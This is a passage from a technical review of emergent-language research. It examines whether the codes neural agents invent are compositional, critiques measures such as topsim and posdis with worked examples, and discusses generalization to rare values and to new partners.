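### Whether pressure from the experimenter counts as emergence

Kharitonov and Baroni ask researchers who want compositional codes to state very clearly which features of their set-up should produce them. This matters because a restriction can do anything from mildly encourage such a code to fully specify it.

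A useful test is whether the agents could have succeeded with a differently structured code. In the third setting of Task and Talk they could not, at least with fixed questions. The agents discovered the code by trial and error and chose which symbol meant what, but the experimenters had determined its structure. In the multi-sender study, 37 of the 80 runs with one sender per ball produced non-compositional codes that worked almost as well as the compositional ones. The structure of the other 43 codes is therefore partly due to how the agents learned.

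*CtD* is closer to teaching. The experimenters choose the basic concepts and the pictures that isolate them one at a time. They say their method assumes that such a set exists, and that an essential next step is for the sender to find the concepts without supervision.

A code that develops under pressure can still count as emergent, since human languages also developed that way. People have limited memories, talk to many partners and have to pass their language on to children. Experiments that imitate these conditions can help explain how language began, even if an experimenter imposes the conditions. It's harder to think of a natural counterpart to a vocabulary with exactly one word for each attribute value.

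Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, offer a practical way to separate the experimenter's contribution from the agents'. Their agents could hear an echo of their own messages and learned to detect when it didn't match what they had meant to send. To check what the agents had learned, Wu and Xiao replaced the echo with the same agent's symbols from a different episode, which kept the overall pattern of symbols but broke their connection to the current message. Researchers could similarly test vocabulary restrictions by choosing vocabulary sizes that don't match the number of attributes or values. If compositional codes still appeared, a match between these numbers could not be the explanation. Wu and Xiao also concede that no design is free of human assumptions, because people choose the environment, the networks and the reward.

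How a code arises matters less to LaCroix's claim than whether agents need it. Engineers who want robots to share a systematic code can impose one, or have the robots use English. But whether such a code arises by default matters for agents that develop their own code without guidance on its form. If passing on goals did require a language-like code, agents that learn only from success at a task would usually lack one.

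## Whether the measures overlook compositional structure

The evidence that language-like codes are rare comes largely from scores such as topsim and posdis. Conklin and Smith (2023), in *Compositionality with Variation Reliably Emerges in Neural Networks*, argue that the codes neural networks invent are "straightforwardly compositional" but vary as human languages do, and that the usual scores lead researchers to mistake this variation for a lack of structure. Conklin's doctoral thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), reprints the study almost unchanged and applies similar measures to the internal states of language models.

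The argument has persuaded some reviewers. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) concludes that there was probably never a real mismatch between humans and neural agents. If so, Chaabouni and colleagues may have found no correlation between compositionality and generalization because of how compositionality was scored.

### Four kinds of variation

Conklin and Smith measure four kinds of variation that are common in human languages. With synonymy, one meaning has several forms, such as "loves" and "adores". With homonymy, one form has several meanings, such as "bank". With free word order, the same parts can come in different orders, as in Basque, where "Ollie Ernest ikusi zuen" and "Ollie ikusi zuen Ernest" both mean "Ollie saw Ernest". With entanglement, one part of the message carries several parts of the meaning, as "went" expresses both going and the past tense,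 which a regular form like "goed" would separate. English is still compositional despite such variation, since speakers can combine "went" with any subject.

A small code with synonyms shows how variation affects the scores. It describes the nine objects with three colours and three shapes. The letters a, b and c stand for colours 0, 1 and 2, and x, y and z stand for shapes 0, 1 and 2. The sender writes each letter in upper or lower case at random, so the object (1, 2) is bz, bZ, Bz or BZ. To the agents, b and B are unrelated symbols, so every value has two names. A receiver that knows all twelve symbols decodes every message perfectly, even for objects it has never seen.

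The code nevertheless scores well below the maximum. Two objects of the same colour but different shapes have messages that differ in one symbol if the sender happens to use the same case for the colour, and in two symbols otherwise. Half of these pairs therefore have messages as far apart as those of objects with nothing in common, and topsim over all pairs of different objects falls from 1 to 0.58. Posdis falls to 0.61, because the first position has 2.58 bits of entropy and only 1.58 of them concern colour.

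Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026) make the same point in their survey, *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages*, using the sentences "My dog is large" and "He is big, my hound". They want versions of topsim that tolerate synonyms and free word order, and they know of no one who has systematically tried other distance measures.

### The experiment

Conklin and Smith used a reconstruction game with short sentences such as "Ollie loves Osgood". Each sentence had a subject, a verb and an object, with 25 options per role, giving 15,625 possible sentences. Messages had up to six symbols from an alphabet of 26. Conklin and Smith trained the agents on 60% of the sentences and used another 10% for an in-domain test and 20% for an out-of-domain test, which combined familiar words in ways as unlike the training sentences as possible. They trained networks of three sizes, 20 times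 each, and analyzed each run at the point where it did best on the out-of-domain test.

The table gives the averages, along with two reference codes that the experimenters wrote. Variation is the mean of the four scores, each ranging from 0 to 1.

| Code | In-domain accuracy | Out-of-domain accuracy | Variation | topsim | posdis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks | 97.5% | 72.9% | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
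| Medium networks | 97.7% | 82.1% | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Large networks | 97.5% | 81.3% | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Perfectly regular code | – | – | 0.03 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Random code | – | – | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All the invented codes were more regular than the random one and much less regular than the ideal. Larger networks produced more variable codes but generalized no worse. Conklin and Smith connect this to the idea that people regularize language partly because they can't remember many rare forms; a network with more memory can handle more variation.

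They also looked closely at the code with the freest word order of the 20 from small networks. Its posdis was only 0.26, but the sender still tended to put verbs at the beginning of the message, subjects in the middle and objects at the end. This is good evidence that a code can have real structure despite a low score.

### How a correlation could disappear

Conklin and Smith then tested how well each variation score predicted the small networks' out-of-domain accuracy during each stretch of 100 passes through the training data. Early in training, more regular codes generalized much better, but this relationship later faded. The in-domain results followed almost the same pattern. They conclude that a code has to be regular enough for the task, and that further regularity makes little difference.

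This could explain the null result of Chaabouni and colleagues. They scored only agents that had mastered the training objects, and by then every code might have been regular enough. This explanation would also fit the contrary results of Rita and colleagues and of Cheng and colleagues, whose agents trained on less than 1% of objects. With so little data, extra regularity may still help when training ends.

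The early correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Accuracy and regularity both rise during training, so they would tend to correlate even if neither affected the other. The regression allows each run its own trend over time but includes no trend common to all runs, so it may not fully remove this effect. Conklin also accepts that regular codes may have done better early on partly because receivers learn them more easily.

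The phrase "regular enough" also doesn't fit the out-of-domain results well. The small networks averaged 73% accuracy, and the reported confidence interval implies that individual runs typically differed from that average by about 15 percentage points. If all their codes had been regular enough for this test, accuracy should have been high in every run. If some codes weren't, the runs with more regular codes should have been more accurate, but late in training they weren't. Something that the variation scores don't measure must have determined which runs succeeded.

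### What the variation scores detect

The four scores all start from the same table of probabilities, which gives the chance of each symbol in each position for each value of an attribute. Write $S_p$ for the symbol in position $p$, $v$ for a value such as colour 1, and $K$ for the number of symbols in the alphabet. The synonymy of a value is

$$\text{synonymy}(v) = \min_p \frac{H(S_p \mid v)}{\log K}$$

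This is the uncertainty about the symbol in whichever position is most predictable for that value. A code's score is the average over all values. Homonymy is the reverse, the uncertainty about the value when the symbol is known.

The score for free word order uses the same entropies as the synonymy score, but averages them over all the values of an attribute before picking the most predictable position. The entanglement score compares these averages for two attributes and is high if they are similar in every position.

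Applying these formulas to the nine objects reveals a problem. The third code below has one name for each value, but the sender puts the colour and shape names in random order, so (1, 2) can be either bz or zb. The fourth is the difference-and-sum code.

| Code | topsim | posdis | Synonymy | Free order | Entanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One name per value, fixed order | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
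| Two names per value, fixed order | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| One name per value, free order | 0.58 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Difference and sum | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The code with synonyms and a fixed order gets the same score for free order as for synonymy, and so does the code with a free order and no synonyms. In the experiment, the average scores for synonymy and free order also differed by only 0.02 or 0.03 at every network size. The scores measure how much a code departs from perfect regularity, but they can't identify which kind of variation is responsible.

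The last row matters more for the dispute. The difference-and-sum code has no synonyms in the ordinary sense, since each object has exactly one message. It still gets the maximum on every variation score, as a random code would, because the symbol for a given colour changes with the shape. An average variation of 0.5 to 0.7 could therefore come from harmless synonyms, from symbols that have meaning only when the receiver combines them, or from both.

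### Measures that fit a rule or a dictionary

The tree reconstruction error of Andreas, which measures how closely a compositional rule can imitate a code, rests on a standard definition from formal semantics. If an object $x$ has parts $x_a$ and $x_b$, and $f$ gives the representation of each, the code is compositional when

$$f(x) = f(x_a) * f(x_b)$$

for some operation $*$ that combines representations. Because a computer searches for the best representations of the parts, the measure does not require a separate position for each attribute.

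Andreas tested the measure on English phrases, using learned vectors for words and two-word phrases. "Application form" and "polo shirt" had some of the lowest errors, and "lip service" and "nest egg" some of the highest. Phrases that people rated as more compositional tended to have lower errors, but the correlation was modest (−0.34).

*Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* (Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi, 2020) compared seven measures on nine handmade codes for colours and shapes. Six of the codes followed rules more complex than one symbol per value. One had a word for "box" but none for "circle", so the sender expressed "circle" as "not box". Most measures detected only the simplest of these rules. Only Andreas's measure scored all six codes well and the random and holistic codes badly.

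This result depends on how flexible the operation $*$ is. Korbak and colleagues mainly used a linear rule, in which each part contributes a fixed amount to the score of every symbol. When they replaced it with a small neural network, the random and holistic codes also scored well, because the network was flexible enough to fit messages that followed no rule.

The linear rule has the opposite weakness, because it can't reproduce the difference-and-sum code for the nine objects. For each position in the message, the rule scores every symbol by adding a number for the object's colour to a number for its shape, then picks the symbol with the highest score. In either position, the code pairs each colour exactly once with each symbol, and does the same for each shape. This remains true if we replace every correct symbol with the next one in the cycle 0, 1, 2. The correct symbols and their replacements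 therefore have the same total score over the nine objects, so the correct symbol can't score highest for every object.

Korbak and colleagues' entangled code probably avoided this problem because it had enough symbols. Their printed example has five values per attribute and ten symbols, so every sum and every difference has its own symbol. Even the most tolerant measure therefore detects only some entangled codes.

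*Concept-Best-Matching* (Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir, 2024) looks for a dictionary instead of a rule. It counts how often each symbol occurs with each concept, such as "red" or "triangle". An algorithm then pairs symbols with concepts, using each symbol and concept at most once, so that the pairs cover as many uses as possible. The score is the share of uses covered. The method also reports ambiguities, where one symbol is used for several concepts, and paraphrases, where a symbol has no concept left to pair with.

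By this standard, only a code with one name per concept is fully compositional. The code with upper and lower case would score 0.5, because the dictionary can include only one of the two names for each value. But the method would report the other half as paraphrases, so a researcher could see that synonyms had lowered the score.

Carmeli and colleagues' own results suggest that synonyms cause little of the trouble. In their harder games, the sender had to describe what a set of objects had in common, using up to four concepts. The table shows the two of these games in which agents had more symbols than concepts, and so had room for synonyms.

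| Game | Accuracy | Matched uses | Ambiguities | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images of shapes, 17 concepts | 83% | 55% | 37% | 8% |
| Synthetic objects, 50 concepts | 77% | 23% | 69% | 8% |

Most of the shortfall came from symbols that served several concepts. These could be homonyms, which a receiver interprets from context, or parts of an entangled code. Concept-best-matching can't distinguish the two. *CtD* reports that agents that had first learned single concepts later got perfect compositionality scores on some datasets, so the standard can be met.

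### Whether the claim can be refuted

Kharitonov and Baroni noted that even the most opaque codes meet the usual linguistic definition of compositionality. Andreas gives a short proof. If every object has its own combination of parts, we can define the operation $*$ as a lookup table that takes a colour and a shape and returns whatever message the sender uses. Every code then satisfies the equation, including a holistic one, so calling a code compositional in this sense tells us nothing about it.

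Conklin and Smith identify compositional codes by successful generalization rather than by this definition, because a receiver could not understand new combinations if their names were arbitrary. This makes part of their conclusion circular. If every code that generalizes counts as compositional, no experiment could find a code that generalizes without being compositional, and the 97% accuracy on new sentences is enough to establish compositionality before anyone measures variation.

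Their reason for the assumption excludes lookup tables but not rules that mix the parts. The rotated code that Kharitonov and Baroni used for points in a circle is a counterexample. It is maximally entangled, which Conklin and Smith themselves say would make a code non-compositional, yet receivers generalized as well with it as with the compositional code. Good generalization is therefore not proof of compositionality, even by Conklin and Smith's own standard. However, people designed the rotated code, so it doesn't show that networks invent similar ones.

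That standard also makes their view refutable. A code that generalizes well but whose symbols mean nothing separately would be a counterexample to the claim that generalization requires compositionality. The view in Conklin's thesis is harder to refute, because it treats compositionality as a yes-or-no property that a system has if it combines parts anywhere, which would include almost any code that follows a rule.

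Researchers also disagree about codes in which no symbol means anything alone. Korbak and colleagues count them as compositional if they follow a suitable rule, a definition that Bailey and colleagues call unconventional. Under concept-best-matching, they count as failures. The dispute is partly about how to define "compositional" and partly about the factual question of whether a symbol keeps its meaning when the symbols around it change.

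### Separating variation from entanglement

Chaabouni and colleagues' shuffling tests already show whether the measures overlook compositional structure in two codes. In the code with a posdis of 0.70, the receiver used one position to resolve ambiguities in the other two. This is close to homonymy in a human language and fits Conklin and Smith's description well.

The code with a posdis of 0.05 fits much less well. If its low score came from synonyms in a fixed order, the receiver should still have been able to read an attribute from its usual position after the experimenters shuffled the other positions, but it almost never could. Free word order can't explain the score either, because the receiver failed completely when the experimenters rearranged the symbols within each message. The remaining explanation is homonymy so extreme that every symbol's meaning depends on the others, which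 is hard to distinguish from entanglement.

A swap test could settle the question for other codes. For each value of an attribute, the experimenter lists the symbols that the sender uses in a given position, then replaces one symbol in a message with another from the same list and gives the altered message to the receiver. If the two symbols are synonyms, the receiver's answer stays the same, as with Bz and bz, which both mean (1, 2).

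In the difference-and-sum code, the three objects of colour 1 have the messages 11, 02 and 20, so 0, 1 and 2 in the first position would all look like names for colour 1. But replacing the 2 in 20 with a 1 gives 10, which stands for (2, 1), so the receiver gets both the colour and the shape wrong.

A receiver might also give the wrong answer to a real synonym just because the altered message is unfamiliar. The experimenter can check for this with the agents' ordinary messages about new objects, which are unfamiliar too. If the receiver answers correctly for nearly all of those but fails on most swaps, the code is entangled. If most swaps leave its answers unchanged even in codes with a very low posdis, Conklin and Smith are right that the usual scores fail to detect some compositional codes.

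## Whether compositionality matters for harder kinds of generalization

Even with a perfect measure of compositionality, researchers would learn little from a test that agents can pass without a compositional code. Auersperger and Pecina argue that this is why Chaabouni and colleagues found almost no link between compositionality and accuracy on new objects. Learning algorithms usually do well when the training and test objects are drawn at random from the same data. Compositionality should matter more when the test data differ from the training data, because a learner that already knows how parts combine can learn a new part from very few examples. Auersperger and Pecina also doubt that standard networks would ever happen to develop codes compositional enough to affect the results.

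Their proposal resembles an older one in philosophy. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes a toy language that Gareth Evans discussed in 1985, in which ten names and ten predicates make 100 sentences. A speaker who knows the words would use the language in exactly the same way as one who has learned all 100 sentences separately. To tell them apart, Evans suggested teaching a speaker one sentence with a new name and checking whether they understand that name with other predicates.

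### A value that is rare in training

Auersperger and Pecina used the same reconstruction game as Chaabouni and colleagues, with two attributes of 100 values each, but made the value 0 rare. The agents trained on 90% of the 9,801 objects without a 0 and on only three objects with one, (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The out-of-domain test used the other 196 objects that contain a 0, such as (0, 52). The agents had seen the value 52 in many training objects, but 0 as a first value in only two.

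They trained 20 pairs of standard networks and 20 pairs with a modified attention mechanism. The order of the symbols determines which one this mechanism attends to, but the content comes mainly from that symbol alone. The mechanism therefore favours codes in which each symbol has its own meaning. The table gives the averages.

| Agents | In-domain accuracy | Out-of-domain accuracy | posdis | bosdis | topsim |
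|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Modified attention | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.83 |

No run with a low posdis or topsim generalized out-of-domain, but many runs with fairly compositional codes also failed. Auersperger and Pecina conclude that compositionality is "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for good generalization.

When the agents made errors, they usually got the common value right and replaced the 0 with the same wrong value, whatever the common value was. Half of the test objects have 0 as their first value and half have it as their second, so agents that learned 0 in only one position scored about 0.5. Most runs scored near 0, 0.5 or 1. The modified pairs' average of 0.42 and the reported spread would fit about 14 of the 20 pairs scoring near 0.5 and only one or two scoring near 1.

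This pattern suggests that the agents struggled to learn the rare part, not to combine it with other parts. An agent that always mistakes 0 for 17 is still treating the two attributes separately. Some pairs may not have learned the three training objects with a 0, since these make up only 0.03% of the training set and failing on them hardly affects training accuracy.

### What "necessary" can mean on this evidence

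There is strong evidence that a compositional code is not sufficient. In a separate experiment, Auersperger and Pecina wrote perfectly compositional messages by hand and trained each agent alone. The standard receiver's out-of-domain accuracy was only 0.44, while the modified receiver's was 1.00. Shrinking the standard receiver's internal state from 500 numbers to 100 raised its accuracy to 0.81, so much of the difficulty came from the network rather than the code.

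The evidence that a compositional code is necessary is much weaker, because the architecture and the codes changed together. Only modified agents succeeded, and nearly all modified agents had a high posdis. Codes with a low posdis came mostly from standard agents, which never succeeded whatever their scores. The experiment therefore included hardly any non-compositional codes in agents that could have passed the test.

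Auersperger and Pecina also calculated the compositionality scores from messages about the test objects, all of which contain a 0. A sender that encodes 0 inconsistently would have lower compositionality and accuracy scores, even if its code for the other 99 values were perfectly regular. The conclusion depends on the measure too, since the modified agents had much lower bosdis scores than the standard ones.

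There is still some reason to think the code mattered. When each agent was trained separately on compositional messages, the standard sender scored 0.83 and the standard receiver 0.44. If their errors were independent, such a pair would score about 0.37, but the standard pairs that invented their own codes scored 0.00. Part of this gap may come from the difficulty of learning to send and receive at the same time.

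Agents can generalize out of domain without a compositional language, at least as posdis measures compositionality. Conklin and Smith's large networks did well on their out-of-domain test with codes whose posdis was close to 0. However, all the words in that test were common in training, so agents did not have to learn a rare part.

Compositionality isn't logically necessary, even for generalizing to a rare value. A sender could give every value a number and transmit the sum and difference of an object's two numbers. A receiver that knew this rule could work out a rare value's number from a single example with a familiar partner, then decode that value with every other partner. The experiment supports at most the conclusion that networks of these two kinds did not find such a solution when they invented their own codes.

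### How much of the task space training covers

Experiments on single networks, with no invented code, also suggest that rare parts make generalization harder. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, trained ordinary networks on families of tasks made from shared modules. One family had 16 modules, each a set of weights for a small network, and each task mixed up to three of them in different strengths. The trained network received an input and a description of the task, and had to produce the mixture's output for that input.

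Larger networks and networks trained on more of the possible tasks did better on held-out mixtures. The number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. Performance did not suffer when a few modules were much more common than the rest, but it dropped noticeably when a few were rare. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that because a rare module appears in only a handful of tasks, a network can use little capacity to memorize those tasks instead of learning the module as a reusable part.

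They also varied how the network learned which task to do. The table shows how well a weighted sum could recover the modules from the description, and how well the network did on new mixtures. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

| Description of the task | Modules recoverable by a weighted sum | Performance on new mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| The strength of each module | 1.00 | 1.00 |
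| The same numbers on rotated axes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A sentence | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The numbers after a scrambling network | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Examples of inputs and correct outputs | −0.23 | 0.97 |

Redhardt and colleagues conclude that any description that preserves the information is enough. In the successful networks, a weighted sum of the internal activity recovered the modules well, even where a weighted sum of the description could not. These networks had in effect undone the scrambling, and they behaved systematically even though some of their instructions had no visible parts. By contrast, some networks that received the modules separately did not keep them separate in their deeper layers, and failed.

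This is good evidence that a message doesn't have to be compositional to get a network to do something new. But the result seems to hold only for large enough networks with broad enough training, because some of the scrambled descriptions required larger networks, and receivers rarely recovered new objects from Kharitonov and Baroni's difference-and-sum code, even though it also preserves all the information.

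Training can be broad without covering most tasks. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026), robots followed instructions that combined several factors, giving 64 possible tasks. Robots trained on a small set of tasks did poorly on new ones, even when the set included every value of every factor. But training on 16 tasks, chosen so that every pair of values appeared together at least once, gave a 78.2% success rate on new tasks, almost the same as the 78.6% overall after training on all 64. *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) reports that networks without built-in bias generalize better when the distribution of parts in the training data has higher entropy. Entropy is highest when all the parts are equally common, which is far from the case when one value appears in only three of about 8,800 objects.

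### When networks can only add up the parts

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, provide a theory of which new combinations a network can handle. It covers kernel models, in which the internal features stay fixed and training adjusts only the weights of a final sum. Very wide neural networks behave in much the same way. If an input has two separate parts, $z_1$ and $z_2$, the output for a combination from the training set is

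$$f(z_1, z_2) = f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2) + f_{12}(z_1, z_2)$$

The last term is specific to that pair. It starts at 0 and changes only if the pair appears in training, so for a new pair the model can only add $f_1(z_1)$ and $f_2(z_2)$.

Some simple problems are impossible under this restriction. Suppose the model must output a positive number if two items belong to the same group and a negative number if they don't. Items A and B belong to one group, and items D and E belong to another. On new pairs, $f_1(A) + f_2(B)$ and $f_1(D) + f_2(E)$ must be positive, while $f_1(A) + f_2(E)$ and $f_1(D) + f_2(B)$ must be negative. But the first two expressions add up to the same total as the last two, so the model can't get all four right.

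Kernel models can also go wrong on problems that adding does solve. Lippl and Stachenfeld considered nine items worth −4 to 4, where the model has to learn the total value of any two. Training includes every pair that contains at least one of $p$ chosen items. On new pairs, the model's answer is the correct total multiplied by

$$m = \frac{pS}{1 + (p-2)S}$$

where $S$ is the share of the internal representation devoted to each single item. If each of the two items gets 40% and the particular pair gets the other 20%, a model that has trained only on pairs containing the item worth 0 has $p = 1$ and $m = 2/3$. It will answer 4 when the correct total is 6. The model has stored part of each training answer in the term for the pair, and that part is missing for new pairs. With five chosen items, $m$ rises to 0.91, so wider coverage reduces the error.

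Lippl and Stachenfeld found the same shrinkage in deep networks that added up the values of images, and more coverage again reduced it. They found a second kind of failure in a task where a context cue determined which of two features mattered. In the hardest version, the cue alone predicted the right answer for two-thirds of the training examples, and deep networks relied on it so heavily that they scored below chance on new combinations. But not every network is restricted to adding, since networks that reshape their internal features during training solved the grouping problem.

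The theory concerns single networks, but it fits Kharitonov and Baroni's results surprisingly well. Receivers generalized with the rotated code, in which each symbol contributes separately to the answer, but not with the difference-and-sum code, in which neither symbol is informative alone and so there are no useful contributions to add. Compositional codes are one of several kinds of code whose parts contribute separately to the answer. Whether the parts contribute separately may be a better guide than compositionality to which codes are easy for networks.

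### New chains of familiar steps

A network can also learn all the parts of an expression and fail to combine them. Lake and Baroni (2023) reported that a network could generalize systematically after training on many small invented languages, each with its own hidden rules. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) retested this method in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*. For each language, the network gets 14 examples and must then translate new expressions. Their version of Lake and Baroni's network, a transformer, translated 95% of expressions correctly on the standard test.

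Willkomm and colleagues then gave the network examples of two rules, one that reverses the order of its arguments and one that keeps it. Some expressions applied the reversing rule, then the other rule, then the reversing rule again. When they tested the inner expression and the outer step separately, the network got both right in 98.8% of cases. It got none of the full expressions right, and usually answered as if all three steps were reversals. Training had included the rules and expressions of the same lengths.

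The network scored almost as well on new pairings of familiar pieces of rules (95%) as on pairings it had practised (96%). But changing one property of a rule, such as the position of the function word, lowered the accuracy of both this network and a second type of network to between 13% and 45%, even though the examples demonstrated the changed rule equally often.

These networks failed even though they received well-formed compositional expressions, which again shows that a compositional code is not sufficient. The results also support Auersperger and Pecina's complaint about easy tests, because about three-quarters of the questions on the standard test belonged to the four types on which both networks scored above 90%. The codes that agents invent for attributes in naming games don't involve chains of rules, so results from those games aren't direct evidence about this kind of novelty.

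### Longer descriptions

Agents may also need to convey more information than they did in training. In *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts*, Samiei, Jamalkhah and Soleymani Baghshah (2026) trained pairs of agents in a referential game with messages of three or four symbols. In two versions of the game, the training images showed one digit or one coloured shape, and the test images showed two. In two others, the agents trained on assorted photographs and were tested on telling similar ones apart, such as images from the same category. The receiver chose among 100 candidates in every test.

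The table gives the accuracy of the best of three kinds of agent. The third column allows longer messages. In the last column, the sender also reads its own message before transmitting it, and adjusts how it writes until it can pick out the target from that message.

| Images | Test like training | Harder test | Harder test, longer messages | With rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 90.1% | 42.0% | 48.1% | 59.4% |
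| Coloured shapes | 88.7% | 47.9% | 47.6% | 55.9% |
| Assorted photographs (ImageNet) | 89.7% | 42.7% | 43.9% | 71.1% |
| Everyday scenes (COCO) | 89.3% | 49.7% | 50.4% | 66.5% |

Accuracy fell by about half in every case, and longer messages barely helped without rehearsal. The agents had never learned to use the extra symbols. Rehearsal helped even though it changed only how the sender wrote messages, so at least part of the problem lay in the messages rather than in what the agents could see. However, rehearsal gave the sender an advantage because it let the sender see the other candidates. The gains were smaller but remained when the sender rehearsed on other test images instead.

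Samiei and colleagues report no compositionality scores for these codes, so their results don't show whether more compositional codes would have generalized better. *CtD* offers some evidence that they would. Agents that had learned only single concepts could describe images by several concepts at once without further training. Their accuracy was 0.81 on coloured shapes and 0.89 on pairs of digits, compared with 0.26 and 0.41 for agents trained only on full descriptions. On QR codes, which have no visible parts to name, the agents trained on full descriptions did better (0.98 compared with 0.48).

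The comparison with Samiei and colleagues' agents is unfair because *CtD* set the length of each message to match the number of concepts, so its agents never had to learn to send longer messages.

### New shapes and larger numbers

*Math Takes Two* (Cooper and Cooper, 2026) tested people and neural networks on describing quantities. The sender sees shapes arranged in rows, columns or grids, and sends a message of up to eight characters from an alphabet of eight. The receiver picks the matching image from four candidates. After developing a code, players practise with feedback on some new shapes and larger numbers, then face more new shapes and numbers without feedback.

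| Players | All test questions | New shape | New number | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pairs of people | 87% | 84% | 73% | 69% |
| Best network overall | 72% | 56% | 69% | 38% |

The people outperformed the networks most on questions with new shapes, but they also had advantages that the networks lacked. They could already count, at least one member of each pair had a technical background, and they spent 30 to 90 minutes discussing their code. The experimenters also trained the networks as a single system to compress an image into symbols and rebuild it, rather than as independent agents.

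The codes people chose are more informative than the scores. Most pairs reserved fixed positions for the type of shape, the number of rows and the number of columns. Such a code is compositional and would have a high posdis, but it failed when an image contained more shapes or more types of shape than the eight characters could cover. Another pair rediscovered the base-three numerals that Cooper and Cooper had used to generate the images, and correctly answered every test question that involved a new shape or number.

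A code with a separate symbol for each quantity can't express a quantity that has no symbol yet, whereas numerals can express it with familiar digits. So a code can be compositional across attributes and still lack the structure that a new case requires. Cooper and Cooper acknowledge that their test doesn't measure compositional structure directly, and that a system might pass by matching images in cruder ways.

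### Where compositional codes still have an advantage

When agents have plenty of training data, those without a compositional code handle new combinations of common parts about as well as those with one. Compositionality is more likely to matter when something has to be added to the code. Suppose a vase is added to the warehouse, and a robot sees one example of a message telling it to take the vase to shelf 12. With a compositional code, the robot can learn the symbol for the vase from this message and use it with all 100 places, whereas with a holistic code it has to learn 100 new messages.

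Entangled codes differ in how easily they can add a new part. A code that sends ordinary sums and differences can give the vase the next free number. Kharitonov and Baroni's code sends remainders, so it has no free number, and extending the cycle would change many existing messages. The advantage therefore belongs to codes that can add a new part without changing existing messages, which a compositional code with a spare symbol can always do.

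The same is true of goals with more parts. If the robot has to bring the lamp and the vase together, a sender with a compositional code can add a symbol, provided that the receiver can read a longer message. A rule that mixes exactly two values doesn't specify how to encode a third. Auersperger and Pecina's results and those of *CtD* suggest that compositional codes have this advantage, but neither experiment gave the same agents compositional and entangled codes and compared them on a rare value or a longer description. The size of the advantage is still unknown.

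## Whether a code can be learned by a partner that did not help invent it

Most experimenters test a code with the same agents that invented it. Those agents have adjusted to each other over thousands of rounds and may share habits that no outsider has. *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (2020) compares this to overfitting. An agent can learn the quirks of its training partner, just as a network can learn the quirks of its training data instead of the general pattern. When that happens, even perfect accuracy on new objects doesn't guarantee that other agents could use the code.

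*Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example. Two agents take turns as sender and receiver. Only the sender sees the state and only the receiver sees the action taken, but both learn whether they succeeded. Suppose agent A sends the signal *x* in state 1, and agent B responds with the action that suits state 1. When they swap roles, B sends *x* in state 2, and A responds with the action that suits state 2. Every round succeeds, even though each agent uses *x* for one state when sending and takes it to mean the other when receiving.

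Some pairs in their simulations settled on such arrangements and then couldn't coordinate with a third agent. This may be partly because the agents had stopped trying new responses long before the newcomer arrived. Groups of three or more agents that all talk to each other avoid the problem. B and C both listen to A, so both learn to read *x* as A sends it. When B sends *x* to C, B succeeds only by using that same meaning, and A then learns to read B's *x* that way too.

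### New receivers for existing codes

Chaabouni and colleagues tested whether structure in a code helps new receivers learn it. They ran 30 games in their largest world, with two attributes of 100 values each, and kept only the codes that gave the original agents at least 80% accuracy on new objects. They then froze each sender so its code couldn't change and trained new receivers from scratch, three of each design. One design matched the original receiver's, one had a tenth as many internal units, and one processed the whole message at once instead of symbol by symbol.

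They measured how quickly each new receiver learned the training objects and how accurate it then was on new ones. The table shows how both measures correlate with posdis.

| New receiver | Correlation with learning speed | Correlation with accuracy on new objects |
|---|---|---|
| Same design as the original | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Smaller | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Whole message at once | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Topsim and bosdis gave almost identical figures, though neither score had shown almost any correlation with the original partners' accuracy on new objects. Structure in a code apparently made a large difference to newcomers, though it made little difference to the agents that invented the code.

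These correlations come from messages of three symbols. They were also clearly positive with most other channel sizes, but with messages of twelve symbols they were weak or absent, and one was negative (−0.28). The published averages leave out the cases with no significant correlation, so the link looks somewhat more consistent than it was.

The significance tests were also lenient. Correlations as low as 0.27 passed the 1% threshold, which requires about 90 data points, so the experimenters seem to have counted each sender's three receivers separately, even though all three learned the same code. If they had counted each of the 30 codes once, a correlation of 0.35 would not have passed, although the others in the table would have.

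Keeping only codes that generalized helped by excluding lookup tables, which no newcomer could extend to new objects. All the codes compared therefore had some regularity, but some were more entangled than others. The experiment can't show that structure caused the faster learning, because the experimenters didn't design the codes. For example, a sender that uses more of the available symbols might get a lower compositionality score and also give newcomers more to learn.

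Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, had already shown that a code's structure affects how fast new receivers learn it, using codes they wrote themselves. They made a perfectly compositional code for 32 objects (eight colours and four shapes) and 100 scrambled versions, which assigned the same messages to the objects at random. New receivers learned the compositional code much faster. Because the scrambled codes were holistic, this shows only that a compositional code is easier to learn than an arbitrary one, not that it is easier than every entangled code. Kharitonov and Baroni's receivers learned one entangled code, a rotated one, as fast as a compositional code.

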